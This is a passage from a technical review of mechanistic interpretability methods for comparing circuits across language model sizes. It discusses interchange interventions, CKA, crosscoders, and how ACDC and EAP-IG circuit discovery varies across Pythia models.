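A more direct test of whether two groups of heads do the same job is to substitute one for the other. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, 2026) did this for two operations within one model, CodeLlama-13B. The model reads which object is in each of seven boxes ("the peach is in Box 1"), then reads an instruction such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and has to complete "Box 1 contains the". They used path patching to find one circuit that retrieves objects from the initial description and another that retrieves objects added by a "put" instruction. Each circuit consists of four groups of heads.

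| Group | What the heads do | Heads in the description circuit | Heads in the "put" circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Collect the object's position at the earlier mention of the box | 10 | 21 |
| C | Look back from the box number in the question and fetch that position | 25 | 40 |
| B | Pass the position to the end of the sentence | 26 | 20 |
| A | Attend to the object at that position and raise its logit | 45 | 37 |

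The circuits shared a fair number of heads in groups A and B but very few in C and D. Tang and colleagues then replaced one group in a circuit with its counterpart from the other circuit and set all heads outside the resulting circuit to their average outputs. They checked whether the right object was still among the model's top predictions. Accuracy was highest when they swapped group D. Comparing the heads alone would have missed this similarity, because the two versions of group D had few heads in common and worked at different places in the text.

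The result varied between models. In Gemma-2-2B, the swap worked well for every group except C. CodeLlama-13B listed the full contents of the box correctly only about 19% of the time. When it failed, it usually named the described objects or the added ones but not both. The circuits therefore explain how the model finds the first object it names, on prompts where that object is correct.

Researchers can't directly repeat this swap between models whose residual streams differ in width. They would have to train a translation between the two streams, and the translation might perform part of the computation they attribute to the head. In any such test, they also need to measure accuracy with the group removed and not replaced, because a circuit that doesn't need the group would pass with any replacement.

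### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Interchange interventions avoid this problem because they move activations only within a model. The researcher starts with a high-level model, a short description of the algorithm in terms of variables. One candidate for IOI has a single variable P, the position of the repeated name:

P = first or second
answer = the name in the other position

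The researcher then proposes a location for P in the network, such as the output of the S-inhibition heads. They run the network on a base sentence, replacing the activations at that location with those from a source sentence. They then check whether the network's answer matches the high-level model's answer for the base sentence when P is set to its value from the source sentence.

If the answers agree for every pair of sentences, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that changing P in the high-level model has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out this approach for neural networks in 2021. In practice, researchers report the proportion of pairs that agree, which also needs a baseline. With random pairs, P has the same value in both sentences half the time, so the answers would agree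 for 50% of pairs even at a location that has no effect.

The choice of source sentence determines which variables the test can tell apart. Suppose the rival hypothesis is a variable R, the repeated name itself, and the base sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Source sentence | Predicted answer if the location holds P | Predicted answer if it holds R |
|---|---|---|
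| "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | John | John |
| "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | Mary | John |

The usual corrupted sentence, in the top row, can't distinguish the two hypotheses, but changing the order of the names can, because the repeated name then becomes Mary while staying in the first position.

Tang and colleagues used the same idea to find out what information group B passes on. Their source prompts used new objects and put the phrases in a different order. When they patched activations in the middle layers, the model named the object at the corresponding position in the base prompt rather than an object from the source prompt, so the activations carried position, not the object's identity. They then searched for a small set of directions in the residual stream that was enough to carry this information. The directions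 found for described objects worked just as well for added objects, and vice versa.

Two models of different sizes realise the same high-level variable if each has a location that passes the test for it. The locations can differ in layer, number of heads and width. If P passed in the small model and R in the large one, that would be evidence that the models use different algorithms, even if both answered every sentence correctly.

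### How a loose description matches almost anything

The coarsest high-level model has one variable, the answer. If the researcher maps that variable to the whole final layer at the last position, patching that layer replaces the base answer with the source answer in any network. Two networks that solve the task will therefore always match at this level, however they compute the answer. A match is informative only if the high-level model includes intermediate variables and predicts something that a rival model doesn't.

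The method for finding the location can also be too flexible. Activations in early layers usually contain enough information to reconstruct the input. In principle, a complicated enough function could recover the input from them, compute P itself, and choose new activations that produce the predicted answer. The test would then succeed even if the network never computed P. Researchers can reduce this risk by searching only for linear directions, allowing the same number of them in both models, testing on new sentences, and running the same search on an untrained network.

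A narrow set of inputs can also make different algorithms look the same. Tang and colleagues found that models handle instructions like "Remove the jar from Box 2" by marking the jar as removed everywhere, not just from Box 2. In the standard prompts each object is in only one box, so this gives the same answers as the correct algorithm. The researchers therefore wrote prompts where the two algorithms give different answers. When the instruction was to remove a hat from a box that didn't contain it, CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped the hat from its actual box 84% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 49% of the time. When the prompt removed an object and later put it in another box, the smaller model left it out 62% of the time and the larger one only 1%. Describing both models as "removes the object" would hide this large difference. The difference may not be due to size, since the models also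 differ in release and training.

Formal definitions of equivalence don't remove the need to decide how strict to be. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines a soft circuit, which gives every edge of the computational graph a score instead of including or excluding it:

c(e) = average change in performance when edge e is ablated

Two soft circuits c and c′ are α-equivalent if the rank correlation between their edge scores is at least α. Sun computed a soft circuit in Gemma-2-2B for each of 64 kinds of addition problem, which differ in how many digits, from one to eight, each of the two numbers has. With α = 0.4, all 64 circuits formed one family. With α = 0.6, there were roughly five families, and as α approached 1, each circuit became its own family. The number of addition circuits attributed to the model can therefore range from one to 64,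 depending on the choice of α.

Sun's five families seem to reflect real differences. Problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number fell into different families, and in some cases swapping the lengths changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. But α-equivalence isn't a mathematical equivalence relation, because two circuits that each have a correlation of 0.6 with a third can be negatively correlated with each other. The ranking also gives every edge the same weight. Gemma-2-2B has over 79,000 edges by Sun's count, so the 200 most important make up about 0.25% of the ranking, and the correlation depends mostly on edges that a conventional circuit would leave out.

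The definition also requires both circuits to have the same edges, so it doesn't apply to most pairs of model sizes. Even for Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, whose graphs match, the arbitrary order of the heads would make the correlation nearly meaningless. One could instead add up the scores between roles, such as from S-inhibition heads to name-movers, and compare the totals, but with only a handful of roles, a high correlation could easily arise by chance.

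### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers can compare representations without knowing anything about the circuit. They run both models on the same n inputs and record the activations at one layer of each. This gives a matrix X with one row per input and one column per dimension of the first model, and a matrix Y for the second. After subtracting each column's average, they can calculate linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

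CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly the dimensions of one model vary with those of the other, and the denominator adjusts for how much each model's activations vary overall. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either model's coordinates or multiplying all its activations by the same number doesn't change the score. X and Y can have different numbers of columns, so it works for models of different widths.

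A small invented example shows why a high score doesn't imply the same circuit. It uses four IOI prompts with these properties:

| Prompt | Setting | Position of the repeated name | Repeated name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | store (+1) | first (+1) | John (+1) |
| 2 | store (+1) | second (−1) | Mary (−1) |
| 3 | park (−1) | first (+1) | Mary (−1) |
| 4 | park (−1) | second (−1) | John (+1) |

Model A has one dimension for the position and one for the setting, and it represents the setting three times as strongly as the position. Model B is the same except that its weaker dimension represents the name instead of the position. Only the two setting dimensions are correlated, so ‖XᵀY‖² = 36² = 1,296. ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are both √(36² + 4²), or about 36.2, so CKA is 1,296 / 1,312, or 0.99. The models look nearly identical even though they represent different variables for solving the task.

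CKA can also give a low score to two models that share the relevant variable. Model C has only one dimension, for the position. It shares this variable exactly with model A, but their score is 16 / (4 × 36.2), or 0.11, because the setting accounts for most of the variation in model A's activations. CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most, which may have nothing to do with the task.

CKA can also rise with model size for purely statistical reasons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two unrelated representations still have a positive score on average. If all dimensions vary independently and by the same amount, this baseline is roughly √(d₁d₂) / n, where d₁ and d₂ are the two widths and n is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, it would be about 0.09 for Pythia-160M compared with Pythia-410M and about 0.14 for Pythia-410M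 compared with Pythia-1.4B, so the larger pair would look more similar even if the representations in both pairs were unrelated.

In real models, a few directions often account for most of the variation in activations, so width may matter less than this suggests. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) relates the baseline to the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions along which the activations vary substantially. In one analysis of BLOOMZ, a family of language models, width didn't drive the trend in CKA with model size. Reducing every model to 128 dimensions left the trend unchanged at middle depth and only slightly weaker at the last layer, from 0.92 to 0.85.

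Depth also biases these comparisons, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A maximum over more comparisons tends to be higher by chance, and the number of comparisons grows with depth, from 288 for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M to 576 for Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B.

Gröger and colleagues correct both biases by shuffling one model's inputs so that they no longer match the other model's, then repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times, and a real score counts only if it exceeds a threshold based on the shuffled scores. They applied this correction to earlier evidence that the representations of vision and language models converge as the models grow. The convergence largely disappeared for CKA and similar measures, but remained for measures of whether the two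 models give an input the same nearest neighbours. With n inputs and k neighbours, the chance level of such a measure is k / (n − 1) at any width, so it is better suited to comparing model sizes.

### Dictionaries shared between models

CKA gives one number for a whole layer, while sparse dictionaries can match individual pieces of information. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of many features, each a direction in the activations, and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. Separately trained autoencoders have unrelated lists of features, so to compare two models, researchers train one dictionary on both.

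The most common version is the crosscoder, which *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) credits to Lindsey and colleagues in 2024. It takes the activations x_A and x_B of both models on the same text and computes one list of feature strengths f, from which it reconstructs both:

f = σ(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + b)
x̂_A = D_A f + b_A
x̂_B = D_B f + b_B

The function σ sets most features to zero. Each model has its own encoder E and decoder D, as *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains, so the two widths can differ. Training penalises reconstruction errors in both models and the use of many features. Column j of each decoder is the direction that feature j has in that model, and the lengths of the two columns show where the feature matters:

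share_B(j) = ‖D_B column j‖ / (‖D_A column j‖ + ‖D_B column j‖)

If the lengths were 0.9 and 1.1, the share would be 0.55 and the researcher would call the feature shared. If they were 0.05 and 0.95, the share would be 0.95 and the feature would seem specific to model B.

These labels partly depend on how the crosscoder is trained. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a bias in the standard crosscoder towards learning shared features. One remedy is to reserve some features, such as 10% of the dictionary, for information common to both models, which leaves the others free to represent differences. However, each reserved feature must have the same decoder vector in both models. That is impossible when the models' widths differ, so researchers can't use the remedy in this form for most comparisons of model size.

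Conversely, a feature can look more specific than it is. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes, warns that this can happen if training suppresses a shared direction in one condition or splits a shared mechanism across several features. It accepts a set of specific features only if the real crosscoder finds at least twice as many as a null crosscoder trained as a control. For a comparison of model sizes, a natural control would be a crosscoder trained on two seeds of the same size. If it found as many "specific" features as the crosscoder trained on two sizes, the count would not be evidence of an effect of scale.

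A universal sparse autoencoder has a harder task, because it computes the features from one model's activations alone and uses them to reconstruct the activations of the others. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains a single dictionary for several language models. When training rewarded reconstruction across models, features computed from one model explained about 60% of the variance in another. Without that reward, they explained 4%. Training one dictionary on several models therefore doesn't guarantee that its features carry over between them.

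Even a well-matched feature shows only that both models represent the same information. The feature for the position of the repeated name could look the same in both models even if one computes it with duplicate-token heads and the other with induction heads. A model might also represent the position without using it. *Crosscoding Through Time* estimates how much setting each feature to zero affects performance. If a shared feature has a similar effect in both models, both probably use it, but they could still compute it differently.

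### A proposed map from small to large models

In *Transformer Field Theory* (2026), Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez propose using a model's responses to small changes to predict where to patch a larger model. They describe each site (a layer, token position and dimension of the residual stream) by a response fingerprint, which records which other sites affect it and which it affects. They hypothesize that related models of different sizes approximate the same underlying pattern of responses, so that corresponding sites have similar fingerprints.

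To use this, a researcher would measure fingerprints in the small model, find the sites in the large model that fit them best, and patch only the most promising ones. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez note that determining the map between the two models also requires anchors from the large model, such as its activations or the results of a few patches.

They didn't test the map. They studied the quantities it would depend on, using GPT-2 models, and found for example that gradients predict the effects of small patches fairly well. Their closest experiment to a size comparison used 20 pairs of prompts such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is". They added the difference between the two prompts' activations to one prompt's run and measured how far the answer moved towards the other capital. In both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, this had little effect in early layers and a large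 effect near the end. That is weak support for the map, since the final position has to encode the answer by the last layers in any model that gets it right.

The amount of data may also be a problem. A complete set of responses between sites in GPT-2 small would have about 22 billion entries for a 16-token prompt, so fingerprints would have to be heavily compressed. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez found that the responses they measured were spread over many entries, which makes it hard to compress them by keeping only the largest. A real test would compare the predicted sites with the results of exhaustive patching in the larger model, and check whether the predictions are more accurate than choosing sites at the same relative depth.

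## How discovery methods and graph size affect the measured circuit

A comparison of two models usually starts from circuits found by an algorithm. The result depends on the algorithm's search method, its threshold, the example sentences and the number of edges in the graph. These factors can differ between a small model and a large one, so the measured circuits can differ even if both models solve the task in the same way.

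### ACDC

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the full computational graph and deletes edges one at a time. It uses pairs of clean and corrupted inputs:

1. Run the full model on the clean inputs and store its predictions.
2. Pick an edge and replace the activation it carries with the one from the corrupted input.
3. Measure how much further this moves the predictions from those of the full model.
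4. If the increase is below a threshold τ, delete the edge, so that it carries the corrupted activation from then on. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Move to the next edge, and stop when no untested edges remain.

The rule in step 4 is

delete edge e from circuit C if D(C without e) − D(C) < τ

where D(C) is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the predictions when only the edges in C carry clean activations. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the threshold in words as a limit on the change from each deletion. Their printed formula compares τ with the total divergence, but their finished circuits have divergences hundreds of times larger than τ, which only fits a limit on the change.

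A higher threshold τ gives a smaller and less faithful circuit. The same threshold also allows more divergence in a larger graph, because the final divergence is the sum of the increases from all the deletions and can be almost as high as τ times the number of deleted edges. With the thresholds that Bayat Makou and colleagues chose, this limit is about 1.4 for Pythia-70M and about 49 for Pythia-1.4B. The actual divergences were far lower, but τ alone doesn't make the circuits of two models equally faithful.

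### EAP-IG

ACDC has to run the model once for every edge it tests, which means over 80,000 runs for Pythia-1.4B. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which Michael Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates the effect of patching every edge at once. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

score(u → v) = (a_u − a′_u) · average of ∂L/∂x_v over m points

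Here a_u and a′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs, x_v is the input to v, and L is the performance measure, such as the logit difference. The gradient ∂L/∂x_v is the rate at which L changes with v's input. EAP-IG computes this gradient at m points on a straight line from the corrupted activations to the clean ones. The researcher then keeps a chosen number of the highest-scoring edges.

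The averaging matters when a component's effect levels off. Suppose L rises one-for-one with x_v until x_v reaches 1 and then stays flat. Suppose also that x_v is 0 on the corrupted input and 2 on the clean one, and that the whole difference comes from u. Patching this edge would change L by 1. The older method, EAP, uses only the gradient at the clean input, which is 0, so it would give the edge a score of 0. With five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. They average 0.4, so the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, close to the true effect.

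EAP-IG is much faster than ACDC. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran both on the IOI task in GPT-2 small for *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, their paper presenting the CircuitKIT software library. Including evaluation, EAP-IG took 87 seconds and ACDC took 55 minutes. However, EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so it may select an edge into a head but none out of it, and such an edge does nothing on its own.

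### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to measure how much a circuit varies when the task stays the same. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again. It then has to predict the sixth word, which is the kind of copying that induction heads do. In the corrupted version, random words replace the repeated five.

They searched for circuits under five conditions. Four used words from different frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and the fifth sampled words in proportion to their frequency. For each condition, they ran ACDC three times, each time on a fresh set of words and 1,050 fresh sequences. With five Pythia models from 70M to 1.4B, this gave 75 circuits. The three repeats measure the combined effect of sampling new examples and running the search again.

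The circuits captured the behaviour. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, and removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero. Pythia-70M is a weaker test because the full model copied correctly only 30% to 67% of the time, depending on the condition.

The circuits' edges varied much more between repeats than their performance did. The average Jaccard similarity between repeats was 0.795 in Pythia-70M and 0.385 in Pythia-1.4B, the lowest of the models tested. Two circuits of equal size with these similarities would share about 89% and 56% of their edges, respectively. Yet when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits on the data from other repeats, their accuracy averaged between 0.990 and 1.017 times their accuracy on their own data, depending on the model.

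Circuits for different frequency bands overlapped only 0.013 to 0.032 less than repeats within a band. To test whether edges found in only one condition had a special function, the researchers added them to the edges common to all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the condition the edges came from and by 0.733 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. Edges that looked specific to rare or common words therefore helped with copying in general.

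The edges common to all five conditions are only part of the mechanism. Alone, they kept 71% of the circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model except the smallest. A researcher who kept only the edges found in all five conditions would wrongly conclude that the large model lacked a common copying circuit.

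To check that the test can detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those six, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the test can distinguish separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

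However, the circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words had more edges and contained most of the edges in the other circuits. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

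### Why one model can have many circuits

ACDC can return different circuits depending on the order in which it tests edges, because a model may have more than one way to do the same step. Suppose edges a and b both carry the position of the repeated name, and either is enough. If ACDC tests a first, it deletes a because b still carries the position. Deleting b as well would lose the position, so ACDC keeps b. If it tests b first, it keeps a instead. Both circuits are faithful and neither has an unnecessary edge, but they share no edges at this step.

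If a task has ten steps and each can use either of two interchangeable edges, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally good circuits. Two searches that choose edges at random will agree on about half the steps, so the Jaccard similarity between their circuits will be about 1/3. With three interchangeable edges per step, it will be about 1/5. Repeated searches could therefore overlap less in larger models just because those models have more interchangeable edges, even if the steps are the same.

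This is non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence fits several explanations and doesn't single one out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied it in networks small enough to check exhaustively. As Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the work, these networks computed simple logical functions, and many different circuits reproduced those functions without error. A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations, and a single algorithm could fit several parts of a network. The number of valid explanations increased greatly with network size.

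Those networks were far simpler than language models, but the Pythia results support the same conclusion. When the researchers ranked edges by EAP-IG score, a separate measure of importance, most edges found in only one condition fell below the cutoff for a circuit of the same size, while edges found in all conditions ranked well above it. The unstable edges therefore tend to be borderline, so a small change in the data can decide which ones ACDC keeps.

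This doesn't show whether the large model has several complete mechanisms for copying. Two circuits with different mechanisms would also work on each other's data if both mechanisms can do the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that telling these possibilities apart would require ablating several circuits together. All 25 heads in Pythia-1.4B that showed the induction pattern on this task belonged to the part common to all five conditions, which is some evidence for a common mechanism.

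### Overlap expected by chance

Two circuits that each contain a large share of the graph will overlap even if they are unrelated. If two random sets each contain a share p of N edges, they have about p²N edges in common and 2pN − p²N edges in total. The expected Jaccard similarity is therefore about

J₀ = p / (2 − p)

One way to correct for this is to calculate (J − J₀) / (1 − J₀), which is 0 at the chance level and 1 for identical circuits. The table shows this value for the repeats of the copying task, using the average share of edges in each model's circuits.

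| Model | Share of edges (p) | Overlap between repeats (J) | Chance overlap (J₀) | Corrected overlap | J / J₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.183 | 0.75 | 4.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.066 | 0.56 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.022 | 0.43 | 20 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.048 | 0.45 | 10 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.014 | 0.38 | 27 |

Chance explains only about a tenth of the fall in overlap from Pythia-70M to Pythia-1.4B. The corrected overlap has a maximum of 1 in every model, so it allows a fairer comparison than the ratio of overlap to chance in the last column. That ratio can't exceed 5.5 in Pythia-70M, even for identical circuits, but it can reach 70 in Pythia-1.4B. The higher limit allows the ratio to rise from 4.4 to 27 even though repeats overlap less in the larger model.

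The number of edges doesn't fully explain the fall in overlap either. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have identical graphs, and Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B have graphs of similar size. In both pairs, the model with more parameters has less overlap, but its circuits are also less faithful. For the circuits used to choose the thresholds, the divergence from the full model rose from 0.28 in Pythia-160M to 0.48 in Pythia-1B, and from 0.29 in Pythia-410M to 0.50 in Pythia-1.4B. A fairer comparison would first match the circuits on faithfulness.

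The correction matters more when circuits contain most of the model. Seth and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits of whole components in six models, removing the lowest-ranked 30%. The overlap between repeats was 0.80 to 0.92, but two random selections of 70% of the components would overlap by 0.54. After correction, the range is about 0.57 to 0.82. In Pythia-1.4B, one of the six models, the uncorrected overlap on the IOI task was 0.90, compared with 0.385 for the edges of the copying circuits. These two figures do not measure the same kind of stability, and the tasks and methods also differ.

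Random edges are also an easy baseline to beat. A discovery method may favour certain parts of a model on any task, so two circuits it finds can overlap more than random sets of edges do for reasons unrelated to the task. A circuit that the same method finds for an unrelated task would be a stricter control.

### Keeping an edge or keeping a whole component

Circuit accuracy also depends on what the researcher leaves intact when testing the circuit. In an edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry clean activations. In a source-level evaluation, a component with at least one selected outgoing edge sends its clean output along all its outgoing edges, including those that ACDC deleted. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that most circuit studies use source-level evaluation.

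Source-level evaluation is more lenient in larger models because each component has more outgoing edges. A head in the first layer of Pythia-70M has 46 outgoing edges, one to each of the 45 components in later layers and one to the output. In Pythia-1.4B, the equivalent head has 392. If ACDC selects only one of these edges, source-level evaluation also restores up to 45 others in the small model and up to 391 in the large one.

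In the extreme case, a circuit could contain one outgoing edge from the input and one from each component. The source-level evaluation would then restore the entire model and give a perfect faithfulness score. Such a circuit would need 55 edges in Pythia-70M (4.2% of the graph) and 409 in Pythia-1.4B (0.5%).

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions and found that keeping all the outputs of the selected components raised accuracy by 0.22 in Pythia-70M and by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B, where it rose from about 0.12 to nearly perfect. Some of this difference arises because Pythia-1.4B had more room to improve. Pythia-70M can't copy well even when intact, so restoring extra edges can't raise its accuracy much.

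Studies that select whole heads have the same problem, because keeping a head normally means keeping all its outputs. If head-level circuits in a small and a large model are both 90% faithful, they aren't necessarily equally precise descriptions.

### When two methods disagree

Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran EAP-IG on the copying task. At the same number of edges, its circuits overlapped less with ACDC's in larger models, and they worked much worse.

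| Model | Overlap of ACDC and EAP-IG | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy at the same size | Edges EAP-IG needs, relative to ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 1.5× |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 2× |
| Pythia-410M | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 3× |
| Pythia-1B | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 3× |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 5× |

The last column gives the smallest EAP-IG circuit that kept at least half the full model's accuracy, among the sizes they tried.

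The overlap between the two methods fell from 0.60 to 0.28 as model size increased, but in all five models it was 71% to 75% of the overlap between two ACDC repeats. This fall could therefore mostly reflect the growing number of edges that neither method selects reliably, rather than increasingly different explanations of how larger models work.

The choice of method also affects how fast the circuit seems to grow. ACDC's copying circuits have about 410 edges in Pythia-70M and about 2,260 in Pythia-1.4B, a five- to sixfold increase. EAP-IG's circuits are 1.5 times as large in the smaller model and 5 times as large in the larger one, which works out to about 610 and 11,300 edges, an increase of about eighteenfold. The comparison is rough because the two methods have different accuracy requirements, but it shows that a growth rate measured with one method may not hold for another.

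EAP-IG did far better than ACDC when Seth and colleagues tested them on GPT-2 small and limited circuits to a fixed number of components. They scored faithfulness both by replacing activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted input (patching) and by setting them to zero (ablation). A score of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's performance. They also counted how many of 15 well-known IOI heads were among each method's 15 highest-ranked components.

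| Method | Patching score | Ablation score | Known IOI heads in the top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

ACDC scored low partly because the test required a fixed number of components. ACDC selects a variable number of edges, which the researchers had to convert. CD-T (contextual decomposition for transformers) splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part for the prediction, then follows the relevant part through the model. Its circuit was about as faithful as EAP-IG's, but its top 15 components included none of the well-known heads, and 12 of them were MLP blocks.

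This is weaker evidence for two separate mechanisms than it appears. The faithfulness scores apply to the whole circuit, which at this setting should contain about 70% of the components, while the comparison with known heads covers only the top 15. A random 70% of the model would include about 10 of the 15 known heads, so CD-T's full circuit may contain many of them, ranked below the top 15. The result also comes from one run by the library's own developers. It does show that two methods can rank components very differently and both produce faithful circuits, so we can't use faithfulness scores to tell which ranking is right.

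### Circuits that recur on every task

Even a circuit that a method finds reliably may not be specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests circuits for both reliability and specificity in five models on six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers selected the 10% of components with the highest EAP-IG scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half the examples.

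These circuits were consistent across examples. In the median case, 89% of the components selected for a single example belonged to the task's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. When the researchers selected individual neurons in the MLP blocks instead of whole components, this difference rose to 29.4 points, but only 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example belonged to the task's circuit.

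The discovery method affected component-level circuits more than the task did. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average when EAP-IG found both. Circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 when one came from EAP-IG and the other from RelP, a related method that replaces the gradient with a different signal. If a researcher used one method for a small model and another for a large one, the difference between methods could easily hide a real similarity between the models' circuits.

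A fixed percentage can also select different kinds of circuits in different models. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% contains about 23 components. The circuits that EAP-IG found in the Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. Two random sets of 23 MLP blocks from the 26 would have an overlap of about 0.79, so much of the overlap between tasks in this model may result from the size limit. Qwen3 4B has 1,188 components but only 36 MLP blocks, so its top 10% contains about 119 components, at least 83 of which must be attention heads.

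Finding similar components in a small and a large model isn't enough to show that they solve a task the same way. If the circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in both models contain the early MLP blocks, the researcher should check whether the circuits for addition contain them too. If they do, the match may reflect how transformers work in general more than how these two models solve the IOI task.

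### Growing and shrinking at the same time

The 75 copying circuits show how much a conclusion about size depends on the unit of measurement. The table below gives their average size in each model, along with the average number of edges in the subject–verb agreement circuits. Edge counts for copying are the share of edges in the circuit multiplied by the total number of edges in the graph.

| Model | Edges in graph | Copying: share | Copying: edges | Agreement: share | Agreement: edges |
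|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 2.3% | 30 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 0.9% | 99 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 0.2% | 133 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 1.5% | 151 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 0.5% | 386 |

From Pythia-70M to Pythia-1.4B, the copying circuit's share of the graph shrinks elevenfold, but its edge count grows more than fivefold because the graph itself grows 61-fold. The share measures how much of the model the task uses, while the count is the number of connections a researcher would have to explain. From Pythia-410M to Pythia-1B, the share instead doubles and the count falls by about three quarters, mostly because the larger model has far fewer heads.

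Comparing Pythia-410M with Pythia-1.4B avoids this problem because their graphs are identical. The copying circuit is about a third smaller in the larger model by either measure, but the agreement circuit is almost three times as large. So even with the same graph, whether the circuit seems to grow or shrink depends on the task.

### Measuring variation within each size first

Before interpreting a difference between sizes, researchers should measure how much the result varies within each size. One source of variation in the copying circuits of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B is how common the words are. The 410M circuit contained an average of 4.9% of the model's edges for the rarest band of words and 4.1% for the most common band, while the 1.4B circuit contained 3.2% and 2.5%. These ranges don't overlap, so word frequency doesn't explain why the larger model's circuit contains a smaller share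 of edges.

The choice of threshold might explain why the copying circuit appears smaller in Pythia-1.4B than in Pythia-410M. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds, each about 2.5 times the next, and chose one for each model by weighing circuit size against faithfulness. The threshold for Pythia-1.4B was one step higher than the one for Pythia-410M, and they report that moving to a neighbouring threshold changed circuit size by a factor of about two to three. If a threshold one step lower doubled the circuit in Pythia-1.4B, that circuit would have about 4,500 edges, more than the one in Pythia-410M, and the two would probably be closer in faithfulness. The apparent shrinkage therefore isn't reliable evidence of an effect of model size.

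Repeats within each model also provide a scale for judging overlap between models. Suppose researchers could match the edges of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, and the copying circuits had an overlap of 0.30. Repeats within the two models overlap by only 0.45 and 0.39, and chance would give about 0.02, so 0.30, though it looks low on its own, would be most of the overlap one could expect even if both models used the same mechanism.

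Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches per condition, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. They also suggest keeping only the edges that most of the searches select, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their tests. Repeating searches can require a lot of compute, since extracting the 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours. The searches also reuse a single trained model of each size, so they don't measure how much the circuit would vary between training seeds.

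## What studies of several model sizes have found

Researchers have compared circuits at three or more sizes in only a few model families. They have mostly found the same types of heads carrying out the same broad steps in small and large models. How many heads there are of each type, and how important they are, varies much more, and not always in a consistent direction. Most of this evidence comes from Pythia and from tasks that even small models can do.

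### Early evidence from induction heads and Chinchilla

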